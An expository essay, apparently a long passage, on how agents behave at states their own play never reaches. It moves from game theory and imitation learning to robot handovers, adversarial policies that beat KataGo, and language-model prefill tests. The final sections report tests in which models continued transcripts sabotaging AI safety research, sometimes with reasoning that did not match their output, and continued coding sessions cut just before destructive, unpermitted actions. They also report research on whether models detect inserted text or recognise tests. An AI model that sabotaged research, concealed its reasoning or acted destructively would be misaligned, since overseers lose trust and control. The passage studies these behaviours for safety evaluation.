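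The experiments used Goofspiel, Leduc poker and Liar's dice, with 25 blueprints from partly finished CFR runs and 20 random ones for each game. The method never made the resulting strategy easier to exploit, and in some cases it reduced the opponent's best possible gain by more than half. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but lost its advantage as they improved. In matches between programs that search only a few moves ahead, unsafe solving did well at Goofspiel and badly at Liar's dice, while the refined version of the original gadget was consistently good at both.

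The 0.001 floor applies to the opponent's past moves. The solver also uses the player's own past moves, weighting each hand the player might hold by how often the blueprint would have reached this point with it. The opponent can't see the player's hand, so its best reply depends on which hands could have made the bet it has just seen. If the blueprint never makes that bet with any hand, all these weights are zero, and the designer must choose what the opponent should believe about the player's hand before the program can compute a move.

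## What observed play can reveal about unreached states

A record of past games may be no better a basis for such beliefs than a designer's guess. If player 1 stops in every round of Reny's original game, the record contains only D1, however long it grows. It would be the same whether player 2 was ready to stop or to continue, and for any value of t from 0 to 1.

### Beliefs that play never contradicts

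In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) studied players who learn from records like this one. The players see the actions others take, but not what others would have done at information sets that play didn't reach. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others. Those beliefs must be correct along the path of play, whereas Nash equilibrium requires them to be correct everywhere.

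Suppose player 1 stops because it believes that player 2 would choose D2. In fact player 2 would choose A2, and player 1 would then choose A1′. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Player 1 gets one point less than it could in every game, and its observations don't reveal the loss. If player 2 would choose D2, stopping would be correct, and the record of play would be the same.

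Both cases at least produce an outcome that some Nash equilibrium also produces. With three players even that can fail. The earlier example in which players 1 and 2 expect different things of player 3 comes from Fudenberg and Levine, and Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, gives its payoffs. Player 1 chooses a or d, and after a, player 2 chooses A or D. If they choose a and A, play ends at (1, 1, 2). Otherwise player 3 chooses L or R without knowing which of them gave it the move:

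| How play reached player 3 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chose d | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 1 |
| Player 1 chose a, player 2 chose D | 0, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Player 1 is willing to choose a only if it thinks R has probability at most 1/3. Player 2 is willing to choose A only if it thinks L has probability at most 1/3. No single belief about player 3 satisfies both conditions, so this outcome can persist only while players 1 and 2 disagree about what player 3 would do.

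Fudenberg and Levine also define a stricter, "consistent" version, in which a player's beliefs must be correct at every information set that can be reached when it follows its own strategy, even if the others depart from theirs. The rationale is that players occasionally meet opponents who act unexpectedly, and so eventually see what follows. In the three-player game, player 1 would see how player 3 responds if player 2 departed from its strategy, and player 2 would see this if player 1 departed. Both must therefore be right about player 3, which rules out their disagreement.

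Consistency doesn't help player 1 in Reny's game. Player 2 gets to move only if player 1 continues, so as long as player 1 keeps stopping, it can't learn whether player 2 would play oddly.

This distinction resembles the one between allowed and excluded sets, since both depend on whether a player's own factor in the reach probability is zero. Consistency, however, depends on the factor of the player who holds a belief about the set, not the player who moves there. In Reny's game, player 2 moves at an allowed set, but player 1's own strategy prevents player 1 from ever observing player 2's choice there.

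Fudenberg and Levine claimed that consistency, together with some other conditions on beliefs, guarantees a Nash outcome. Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, found a counterexample and proved a corrected theorem using a stronger form of consistency. The original corollary still holds for games with "observed deviators", in which a departure always reveals who departed. These include two-player games with perfect recall, but not the three-player game, because player 3 can't tell which of the other two players gave it the move.

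Players can also experiment. If player 1 continues once, it loses a point when player 2 stops, but it may discover that it can gain a point in every later game, so a patient player should try it. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) cites the pair's earlier finding that patient players will correct false beliefs about play one step off the path. False beliefs about play two or more steps off the path can persist, however patient the players are.

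Player 2's belief is about t, which is two steps off the path of play. If player 2 expects D1′, it stops whenever player 1 experiments, and player 1 correctly learns that continuing isn't worthwhile. To test its belief, player 2 would have to experiment too, but it moves only during player 1's rare experiments, so it would have few chances to use what it learned.

Knowledge of payoffs can sometimes replace observation. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) refines self-confirming equilibrium by letting players use information about their opponents' payoffs. With that information, player 2 could work out that A1′ is worth more to player 1 than D1′. But it would still have to assume that a player who has just departed from its usual play is trying to maximize those payoffs, and Reny questions that assumption.

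A learned policy that samples from a softmax layer gives every action some probability, so a long enough log will contain a few visits to states the policy almost never reaches. Suppose a log contains three visits to player 1's second move, and the policy chose A1′ each time. If t, the probability of choosing A1′ there, were 1/3 or less, the chance of this would be at most 1/27, so the log is fairly good evidence that player 2 should continue. It is much weaker evidence about the exact value of t. Even ten visits, all ending in A1′, would be compatible at the usual 5% level with any t above about 0.74.

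### Copying an expert exactly

The same gap in the record is a problem for programs that learn by imitation. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, study a mediator that recommends actions to several agents, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The mediator learns from recordings of an expert mediator, such as an earlier version of the app. The setting is a Markov game that lasts H steps, where H is called the horizon. At each step all agents act at once, and their joint action determines the chances of each possible next state.

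Let σ be the learner's recommendations and σ_E the expert's. Write $J_i(\sigma)$ for agent i's expected total reward if everyone obeys σ, and $J_i(\sigma,\phi)$ for its reward if agent i alone changes its actions according to some rule φ. The value gap is the most that any agent loses when everyone obeys the learner instead of the expert:

$$\max_i\,[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)].$$

The regret of σ is the most that any agent could gain by disobeying:

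$$R(\sigma)=\max_{i,\phi}\,[J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma)].$$

The regret gap is $R(\sigma)-R(\sigma_E)$. If the expert's recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, $R(\sigma_E)$ is zero, and the regret gap measures how far the learner is from such an equilibrium.

Agent i's gain from disobeying the learner splits into three terms:

$$\begin{aligned}J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma)={}&[J_i(\sigma,\phi)-J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)]\\&+[J_i(\sigma_E,\phi)-J_i(\sigma_E)]\\&+[J_i(\sigma_E)-J_i(\sigma)].\end{aligned}$$

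The last bracket is the value gap for agent i, which imitation can reduce. The middle bracket is what the agent would gain by disobeying the expert, which the learner cannot change. The first bracket compares the same disobedience under the two mediators. It depends on what each would recommend at the states the disobedience leads to, and the recordings may contain none of those states.

In Tang and colleagues' example, two agents share every reward and have three actions each, a₁, a₂ and a₃. At the start the expert tells both to choose a₁, which leads through states that give no reward. If agent 1 chooses a₂ instead, play goes to a state s₁ that the expert never visits. From s₁, the agents reach a rewarding path only if agent 1 chooses a₂ and agent 2 chooses a₁. That path gives them a reward of 1 at each of H − 2 steps.

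At s₁ the expert would tell both agents to choose a₃. Agent 1 can't get to the rewarding path alone, so it has no reason to disobey. The learner has never seen s₁ and happens to recommend a₁ to both agents there. Everywhere else it copies the expert, so the frequency of every state and action matches the expert's, and the value gap is zero. But agent 1 can then collect H − 2 by choosing a₂ at the start and again at s₁. With a horizon of 100, its gain from disobeying rises from 0 to 98.

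The disobedience helps both agents in this example, but with different rewards, agent 1 could gain at agent 2's expense. The example proves that perfect imitation of visible play can fail to preserve an equilibrium.

Only the recommendation to agent 2 at s₁ matters for this result, because agent 1 has already disobeyed once and can ignore what the learner tells it there. Agent 1's recommended strategy rules out reaching s₁, while agent 2's does not. Nash equilibrium likewise restricts an unused choice only where that choice deters another agent.

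With a single agent, the regret gap and the value gap are equal, because there are no other agents whose unrecorded responses the learner could get wrong. The best way to disobey is to follow an optimal policy π*, so the learner's regret is $J(\pi^*)-J(\sigma)$ and the expert's is $J(\pi^*)-J(\sigma_E)$. Subtracting the expert's regret from the learner's gives the value gap.

Gaps in the recordings can still hurt a single imitator, because its own errors may take it to unfamiliar states. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's action at each recorded state. If its average error is ε, the value gap can grow in proportion to εH², since one early error can spoil the rest of the episode. Inverse reinforcement learning lets the learner practise in the environment and see where its policy leads, which reduces the growth to εH. With several agents, this practice reduces the value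 gap but not, in general, the regret gap, because it doesn't show the learner what the expert would have recommended after another agent disobeyed.

### Two ways to obtain the missing recommendations

One remedy is to use recordings in which the expert visits every state with probability at least β. The regret gap for behaviour cloning is then at most of order εuH/β, where u bounds the loss from a single wrong step. This guarantee can be very weak when β is small.

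In a variant of the example, the horizon is 10 and the expert visits s₁ in 2% of episodes. There, it recommends the rewarding combination half the time and tells both agents to choose a₃ the other half. The learner copies the expert except that it tells both agents to choose a₁ when the expert would tell them to choose a₃. Its error averaged over all decisions is one in a thousand, but the most that an agent can gain by disobeying rises from 3.92 to 7.92.

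Tang and colleagues' algorithm MALICE removes the factor 1/β from the bound by weighting each recorded state according to how often disobeying the learner's current recommendations would lead there. Errors at s₁ then count for far more than its 2% share of episodes suggests. However, weighting can't help at states with no recordings, and when data is limited, a few rare examples may dominate the training.

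Their other algorithm, BLADES, simulates each way an agent could disobey, asks the expert what it would recommend at the resulting states, and adds the answers to the training data, so the expert doesn't need to have visited every state. Its regret gap is also at most of order εuH.

Both algorithms go through every way an agent could deviate from its recommended actions. An agent with three actions and ten states has 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, deterministic rules for responding to its recommendations. Tang and colleagues call the algorithms idealized and leave practical versions to future work.

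Later papers confirm that the difficulty also arises without mediators. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) studies learners that copy a Nash equilibrium. It finds that even a learner that matches the expert's frequencies exactly has a meaningful guarantee only if every state is covered and both states and actions are matched. It also bounds the damage from behaviour cloning under a condition related to dominant strategies. This makes sense because a player whose action is best whatever the others do loses nothing by misjudging them.

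### Which deviations the data must contain

Some purposes don't require full coverage. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) look for the least coverage that lets a learner find a strategy pair close to equilibrium. The learner has a fixed set of recorded states, actions and rewards from a two-player zero-sum Markov game, and it can't play any further games.

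For a single agent, recordings that cover an optimal policy are enough. The learner can be pessimistic, assuming the worst about anything the recordings don't show, and so avoid preferring an untested action. With two players, even recordings that cover the equilibrium and nearly everything else can fail. Cui and Du prove this with two one-step games that differ in a single payoff. Player 1 picks the row and wants a high number, and player 2 picks the column and wants a low one:

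| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in the first game, 1 in the second | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) in the first game and (a₂, b₂) in the second. Suppose the recordings cover every combination except a₂ with b₁. They include the equilibrium in both games, but even unlimited recordings can't show which game is being played, so the learner must give one answer for both. If it has both players choose their two actions equally often, the gains they could make by switching add up to 0.25 in either game, and no other answer gives a smaller total in both games.

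The missing entry is a one-sided deviation. In the first game it would tell player 1 what switching to a₂ earns, and in the second it would tell player 2 what switching to b₁ costs. Cui and Du's condition, unilateral concentration, requires the recordings to cover everything that can happen when one player keeps to its equilibrium strategy and the other does anything at all. They prove that no weaker condition is enough, and that this one is. With n samples, the remaining gap is at most of order

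$$\sqrt{C^*SABH^3/n},$$

ignoring logarithms. S is the number of states, and A and B are the numbers of actions the two players have. C* compares how often a one-sided deviation would lead to a situation with how often the recordings contain it, and takes the largest such ratio. If the recordings contain an important deviation a hundred times less often, the bound requires about a hundred times as many samples.

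The algorithm works backward from the last step and is pessimistic for each player separately. Where data are scarce, it underestimates the reward when choosing for player 1 and overestimates it when choosing for player 2.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) finds a similar dependence when the learner uses behaviour cloning on demonstrations from an equilibrium pair. The amount of data the learner needs depends on how well the demonstrations cover the states that a deviation would reach, even if the learner knows exactly how actions change the state.

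The data must include states that a player reaches only through its own deviation, as long as the opponent is still playing its equilibrium strategy, because the player needs to know what it would give up by not deviating. This doesn't imply that the player's plan must specify an action in those states, since the data are only evidence that the plan is right.

The zero-sum version of Reny's game has an equilibrium in which player 1 stops and player 2 would stop too. Unilateral concentration requires recordings of what happens when player 1 continues and player 2 stops. It doesn't require recordings of player 1's second move, because play gets there only if both players deviate. Those recordings aren't needed, since t doesn't affect what D1 or D2 guarantees.

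In the original game, the same recordings are enough to confirm that D1 and D2 form a Nash equilibrium, but they don't show that both players could have had 3. Discovering that, or checking whether D2 is a sensible choice, requires data from a state that the players reach only if both deviate.

### Betting on moves that nobody makes

An experimenter can also ask players what they expect. With money at stake, the usual method is a side bet that pays if the prediction is right. Siniscalchi shows why side bets fail at unreached states, using Ann's earlier choice between a sure 2 and a coordination game with Bob. Ann's best result inside the game is for both to choose B, which gives her 3 and Bob 1. Bob would prefer that both choose S, which gives him 3. He gets nothing if their choices differ, and 2 if Ann stays out. In the equilibrium Siniscalchi considers, Ann stays out, and both would choose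 S if she entered.

Suppose the experimenter wants to know what Bob would expect Ann to do if she went in. The experimenter can't offer Bob a bet at that point, because Ann never goes in. Asking Bob at the start for the probability that she goes in and chooses S doesn't help either. He assigns zero to that and zero to her going in at all, so the probability of S given that she goes in is 0/0, which is undefined.

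To learn Ann's beliefs about Bob, the experimenter can offer her a bet at the start on what he would choose. But she has no reason to bet carefully, because she knows that her own decision to stay out will prevent anyone from settling the bet. The obstacle is her own factor in the reach probability, whereas for Bob it is the other player's.

Removing Ann's option to stay out would ensure that the coordination game is played, but it might also change what the players believe. When Ann gives up a sure 2 to go in, Bob may infer that she is hoping for 3 and will choose B. If she had no alternative, he could infer nothing from her going in. Siniscalchi notes that the same objection applies if the experimenter sends Ann in only with a small probability after she chooses to stay out.

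His alternative starts with a stricter standard of rationality. A player has a belief about the others' strategies at the start and at each of its information sets. A perturbation of those beliefs is a sequence of probability distributions $p^1,p^2,\dots$ over the others' strategies. Each distribution gives positive probability to the others playing in a way that allows each of the player's information sets, and the resulting conditional probabilities approach the player's stated beliefs. A strategy $s_i$ is structurally rational if, for at least one perturbation,

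$$U_i(s_i,p^k)\ge U_i(t_i,p^k)\quad\text{for every strategy } t_i \text{ and every } k.$$

Here $U_i$ is the payoff the player expects before the game starts. The player therefore treats every unexpected move by the other players as possible, though perhaps extremely unlikely.

A small centipede game shows how structural rationality differs from weak sequential rationality. Ann can take 2 immediately or pass to Bob. Bob can end the game, which gives Ann 2, or pass back, which lets her choose between 4 and 3. Ann is certain that Bob would end the game, so taking 2 and passing look equally good to her, and weak sequential rationality allows both. But if Bob passes back with some tiny probability δ, passing and then taking 4 is worth 2 + 2δ to Ann, so it is her only structurally rational strategy.

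Structural rationality implies weak sequential rationality. Neither restricts a player's instructions at information sets that the player's own strategy rules out. Structural rationality leaves these instructions free because it allows for surprises only from other players. If staying out is best for Ann, "stay out, and choose B inside" and "stay out, and choose S inside" are equally acceptable.

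### Rewarding players for keeping to their reports

Siniscalchi's mechanism settles bets on what players report instead of on what they do. It works as follows:

1. Every player privately reports a strategy and chooses a bet. In the simplest case, the bet is a choice between a prize if the others' reported strategies match some prediction and a fixed amount p. Both pay nothing if the others' reports rule out the information set in question.
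2. The experimenter picks one player at random. That player now plays the original game, while the experimenter carries out the strategies that the others reported.
3. The selected player receives one of three prizes with equal chances: its payoff from the game, its winnings from the bet, or a small bonus if its moves were consistent with its report. The other players receive a fixed amount.

The bonus gives players a reason to report what they will actually do, including after moves they don't expect. The random selection preserves the incentives of the original game. If players are structurally rational and have the same beliefs about reports as about play in the original game, their bets show whether they think the probability of the predicted event is above or below p.

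This is a version of Reinhard Selten's 1967 strategy method, in which players commit to a complete strategy. Here they only announce one, and the selected player can still depart from it.

Ann's bet on Bob now works, because Bob reports a choice even if Ann stays out. Bob's bet on Ann is reliable only if he thinks she may have reported going in. Suppose he is sure that she would choose S if she went in, and he is offered either a prize of 1 if she goes in and chooses S, or 0.5 if she goes in, whatever she chooses. If he thinks there is a chance δ that she has reported going in, the first bet is worth δ and the second δ/2, so the first is better whenever δ is positive. At δ = 0 both are worth nothing, and Siniscalchi gives a sequential equilibrium in which Bob takes the wrong bet.

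Bob's incentive to choose S in his own report is just as small, since his choice matters only if Ann goes in. Ann's bet on that report therefore also depends on Bob taking seriously the unlikely event that she goes in. The theorem is valid, but people often ignore stakes this small, so I expect real experiments to produce noisier answers than the theorem implies.

Reports can also fail because a player prefers to keep its plan secret. In the three-player game, player 3 gets 2 as long as the others disagree about what it would do, and at most 1 if it ever moves. Bonanno mentions Joseph Greenberg's observation that player 3 would therefore refuse to reveal its plan. Siniscalchi's mechanism removes this motive because no player sees another's report before submitting their own.

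The mechanism does not reveal what a player would do at information sets that her own plan excludes. Ann can report "out", "in, then B" or "in, then S", which are plans and not full strategies. If she reports "out", the experimenter never learns what she would do inside. Likewise, in Reny's game, a player 1 who intends to stop would report D1, which would leave t unspecified.

### Policies that answer any query

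A learned policy with fixed parameters needs no bonus, because anyone with access to it can give it the observations for player 1's second move and read off t, even if the policy always stops. Bonanno doubts that questions about unreached choices have clear answers for people. On the standard philosophical account, answering them requires finding the possible world most like ours in which the player does get to move, and the game doesn't specify which world that is. A fixed policy avoids this difficulty because it can be run directly on the observations for the unreached move.

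Siniscalchi's warning about modified games is also weaker for a fixed policy. Forcing Ann to go in may change how she and Bob reason, but a fixed policy that receives exactly the same input returns the same distribution, however play got there. The warning still applies if the test input differs from what the policy would observe in play, for example because it leaves out the policy's own earlier move. It applies fully to training, because a policy trained in a game that sometimes forces it to continue may differ, at every state, from one trained in the original game.

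Beliefs are harder to obtain than actions. If player 2's policy returns D2, it may have learned that player 1 tends to choose D1′, or it may never have been trained at that state. Side bets distinguish such cases in people, who adjust their choices to the money on offer. A policy trained only to choose between D2 and A2 has no output for a bet, and adding one would require more training, which could change the policy.

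A query also doesn't show whether the action is good. Whether D2 is right depends on t, so judging player 2's policy requires querying player 1's policy too. With hidden information, judging the policy also requires a belief about how play reached that state.

BLADES needs answers from the expert, and access to the learner can't replace them. If the expert is a program that still runs, its answers are easy to get. But a company that has kept only the logs of its old navigation app can't find out what that app would have recommended at s₁, even if it can query the new one there.

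## How learned policies behave when placed in states they would not have entered

What a policy would do at a state it rules out matters in practice only if something puts it there. This can happen to a trained policy in at least four ways:

- It makes an execution error, for example when a robot's foot slips or a program happens to sample a very unlikely action.
- It takes over partway through from a person or another agent, as a self-driving system does when a driver hands over control.
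- An operator restarts it in the middle of a recorded run, which testers often do deliberately.
- It continues work that an earlier version of the same system began.

A small error usually leaves the policy close to states it was trained on. In the other three cases, someone else may have made every earlier choice, so the policy's own plan doesn't limit where it starts.

### Robots that take over from other robots

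In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) tested takeovers with four simulated robots that learn to run without falling: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four reinforcement learning algorithms, 160 agents in all. The algorithms included Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which gives the agent an extra reward for randomizing.

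In Lan and colleagues' "relay evaluation", one agent (the stranger) controls the robot for a while, and then a test agent takes over. The robot must still be able to succeed from the handover state, since no policy can save a robot that is already toppling. Lan and colleagues call a state controllable if some run with a high total reward passes through it and continues for long enough afterwards. To find such states, they had each stranger make 200 runs, kept the 100 with the highest rewards, and took five states from each. The test agent failed if the robot fell within a set number of steps after the handover.

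Failures were common even when the two agents had learned with the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds:

| Robot | Algorithm | Failures when continuing own runs | Failures when continuing strangers' runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Walker | PPO | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Walker | SAC | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Hopper | PPO | 0.9% | 56.5% |
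| Hopper | SAC | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Ant | PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Ant | SAC | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Individual agents varied widely around these averages. For SAC on the humanoid, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points. The ant rarely fell because it has four legs, so the damage from an unfamiliar state depends a good deal on how easily mistakes lead to failure in the task.

Lan and colleagues saw that each SAC humanoid agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in one fixed posture, and that the posture differed between agents. An agent that took over from another had to move the robot from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling. Training agents to withstand disturbed observations didn't reliably help. On the walker, such agents failed about as often as ordinary PPO agents.

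These results bear on excluded states. A robot's position varies continuously, so any exact state has probability zero even on the agent's own runs, and the relevant test is whether those runs come close to it. A two-dimensional map of the states that six humanoid agents visited showed almost no overlap between agents. Such maps can exaggerate gaps, but the failure rates also suggest little overlap. Reny's requirement doesn't constrain the test agent at a stranger's state. Kreps and Wilson's requires a good continuation there, and the strangers' own runs prove that one existed. The PPO humanoids therefore nearly met Reny's weaker requirement but usually failed Kreps and Wilson's.

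The agents' own estimates of future reward gave some warning of failure. On the humanoid, SAC agents' estimates averaged 590 at states from their own runs. At states from other SAC agents' runs, they averaged 305 where the test agent went on to succeed and 103 where it went on to fail. The estimates in these last two groups overlapped considerably, so a low estimate is a useful but unreliable sign of failure.

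### Training from unfamiliar starting points

Lan and colleagues' first remedy was to train other SAC agents beforehand and start about 90% of the new agent's training runs from states in those agents' good runs. With one extra agent, the failure rate on the humanoid rose from 38% to 56%, perhaps because the new agent learned that one agent's behavior too closely. With eight, the rate fell to 11%, though training eight extra agents takes a lot of compute.

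Their less compute-intensive method, Self-Trajectory Augmentation, starts some training runs from states in the agent's own earlier runs. The agent's behavior changes during training, so those earlier runs contain postures it no longer adopts. The method saves a state if the next 50 steps earned a high reward. To choose a starting point, it draws five saved states and picks the one where the agent currently predicts the least reward.

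On the humanoid, the method reduced failures from 38.0% to 5.8% after SAC strangers and from 48.8% to 10.0% after PPO strangers. After the hardest strangers, PPO agents trained to withstand disturbed observations, failures fell from 83.8% to 25.2%. Ordinary performance didn't suffer, and training needed no extra simulation steps. When the method chose randomly among saved states, failures after SAC strangers fell only to 19.7%, which means that much of the benefit came from practising in states where the agent expected to do badly.

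This result is encouraging for anyone who wants good behaviour at excluded states, because ordinary play hardly suffered. But the algorithms date from between 2017 and 2021, and each agent had learned a single task from nearly the same starting position every time. The failure rates show that a policy can score well and still fail badly a short distance from its usual states, but we therefore can't infer from them how often current systems fail after a takeover.

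### Go programs and positions that ordinary opponents avoid

Superhuman Go programs have a weakness that looks similar but concerns allowed states. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines.

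Wang and colleagues trained an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict replies but couldn't see the network's parameters. The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. When Wang and colleagues prohibited early passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

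They then repeated the training against the patched program, and the new adversary learned a better strategy. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, where they estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until just before it lost the ring, often until the move before.

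The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it didn't win by being a better player. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server.

KataGo placed every stone in those rings itself, so its own strategy allows the losing positions. They were rare in training because its opponent, a copy of itself, seldom led the game to them. KataGo's blunders therefore violate Reny's requirement as fully as Kreps and Wilson's. They also violate Nash equilibrium, because in a zero-sum game no opponent can gain by departing from equilibrium, and the adversary gained a great deal. The robots' failures differ because no opponent playing within the rules could have brought them to a stranger's posture.

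Wang and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment that put KataGo in states it would not have entered. Lan and others added two moves to a Go board and found that KataGo, with fewer than 50 visits, could then play badly. The move history implied that KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move. Wang and colleagues call this unrealistic, because an attacker who could force KataGo's moves could simply make it resign. That is a good objection if the goal is to beat KataGo, but players also use KataGo to analyse games, and those games regularly contain positions that follow moves it would not have made.

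### What the Go defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network trained this way, at 32 visits. After more training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

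Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again after KataGo had practised on more positions, along with two others. One was nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas, with a vision transformer. Some Go programmers had suspected that the local view caused the weakness. Newly trained adversaries beat all three:

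| Defence | Type of attack | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, last adversary | ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, new adversary | ring | 512 | 81% |
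| Nine rounds of training, new adversary | ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The drop from 81% to 4% shows that one of the new attacks stopped working once KataGo searched more. In the nine rounds, KataGo with at least 16 visits usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. But the new adversary needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program.

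The different rings look much alike to a human player, who can easily defend against all of them. KataGo's training on some of them didn't carry over reliably to the rest. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes much less computing power than finding a new one. In their nine rounds, the attacking side used 18 times as much as the defending side. They suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work.

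In the Go experiments, success against known attacks did not reliably predict success against an adversary that could search for new ones. The good results of Self-Trajectory Augmentation therefore call for some caution, because Lan and colleagues tested it with unfamiliar agents that had simply learned to run, and nobody searched for the handover states that would hurt it most.

### Language models that continue someone else's work

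Putting a language model in an unfamiliar state is much easier. The model receives the conversation so far as text, including its own earlier turns, so a tester can write those turns or copy them from another model. Researchers call this inserted text a prefill.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of this kind. External testers checked whether the model, working as a research agent, would compromise AI safety research. It never did so when it began the work itself. The testers then started it partway through transcripts that already contained small actions compromising the research. An early version continued the attempt in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

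When the early version of Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning didn't match its output in 65% of cases, which suggests concealment, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Multiplying these rates by how often each model continued gives the share of all cases in which it continued with such a mismatch, which was about 8% for the early version of Mythos Preview and less than 0.2% for Opus 4.6.

A model that never starts compromising research would never, or almost never, reach the states in these transcripts by following its own policy. The card therefore cautions that deployed models may never encounter them. This reasoning applies to a model that works alone from the start, but a model that takes over from a different model, or from an earlier version of itself, could inherit an attempt to compromise research that it did not begin. The card also says that it is useful to know whether models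 would surface and fix such attempts.

The zero rate is also uncertain. The testers tried a limited number of scenarios, and the models could often tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. With transcripts from the continuation test, Mythos Preview was correct 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 80%. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so it might enter these states rarely rather than never.

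The robot and language model tests involve different dangers. In the robot test, the strangers' runs had been going well, and the test agent failed because it lacked the skill to continue them. In the language model test, the earlier research was already bad, and the model might competently continue it when it should have stopped and reported the problem. Failure therefore means different things in the two tests, and a rate of 12% can't be compared with one of 82%.

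In another test, Anthropic collected internal coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. It cut each session just before that action and had both models generate the next action, so each model continued the other's sessions as well as its own. The Mythos Preview sessions came from several versions of the model, so the test also covers a later version continuing an earlier one's work.

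Mythos Preview was less destructive on both sets, but how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions Anthropic used. All the rates were below 50%, even though a model had acted destructively at that point in every session. This is probably partly because the sessions were selected for destructive actions. If a model acts destructively one time in ten, the collection will contain only the sessions where it did, and a new attempt from the same point usually won't be destructive.

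A model's own sessions show how it behaves only in states it reaches, however rarely. Another model's sessions can place it in states its own choices exclude, though they may not always do so, because the two models may work in much the same way. Since the results depended on whose sessions were used, a developer can't assume that tests on another model's transcripts will give the same rates as tests on the model's own.

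### Whether a model can tell that the history is not its own

A fixed model's output depends only on the text it receives, so it can detect a prefill only if the text differs from what it would have written. This means detecting that its own factor in the reach probability, the probability that it would have written that text, is small.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell when text has been inserted into their context. They used harmless preferences, such as whether a model prefers independent or blockbuster games, and kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings. They then inserted text that argued for the opposite answer in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or as a complete earlier turn, and asked the model whether any of the earlier text had been inserted.

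Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where the text was inserted, and had no false positives. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. It often returned to its usual answer without reporting that anything was wrong. Across all the models tested, detecting an insertion and resisting it were almost uncorrelated. Detection depended mainly on writing style, while resistance depended mainly on whether the text contradicted the model's usual preference.

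When Wang, Mahajan and colleagues used transcripts of seriously misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 responded in 88% of cases that the earlier turns were not its own. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because we don't know how often the model would give the same answer about misaligned turns it had written. These states are interesting because the model almost never reaches them, but that rarity also makes examples of its own misaligned turns hard to obtain.

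On transcripts of programming tasks, Opus 4.6 almost always labeled the earlier turns as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had written. Some models attributed successful work to themselves more often than failed work. Opus 4.5 also used hidden formatting tags, which the testing software had added by accident, as a clue to authorship.

In a more controlled comparison, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues replaced single turns in ordinary conversations. Given one original and one replaced turn, Opus 4.6 would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the researchers only asked models to continue the conversation, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned a replaced turn, and they rarely did.

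A model's ability to tell that someone else wrote the history it is given can damage a test, but how much depends on how the model is supposed to have reached that state. If the test represents taking over from another agent, the model could notice the foreign history in real use too, so recognition is part of the behaviour being measured. If the test represents the model's own lapse, recognition gives it a clue it would not have in the real case. A model that continues its own bad work might disown the same work in a transcript someone else wrote, and the test would make it look safer than it is. Imitating the model's style makes the insertion harder to detect, but cannot show that the model would ever have written it.

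## Which unreached states an overseer should inspect, and how

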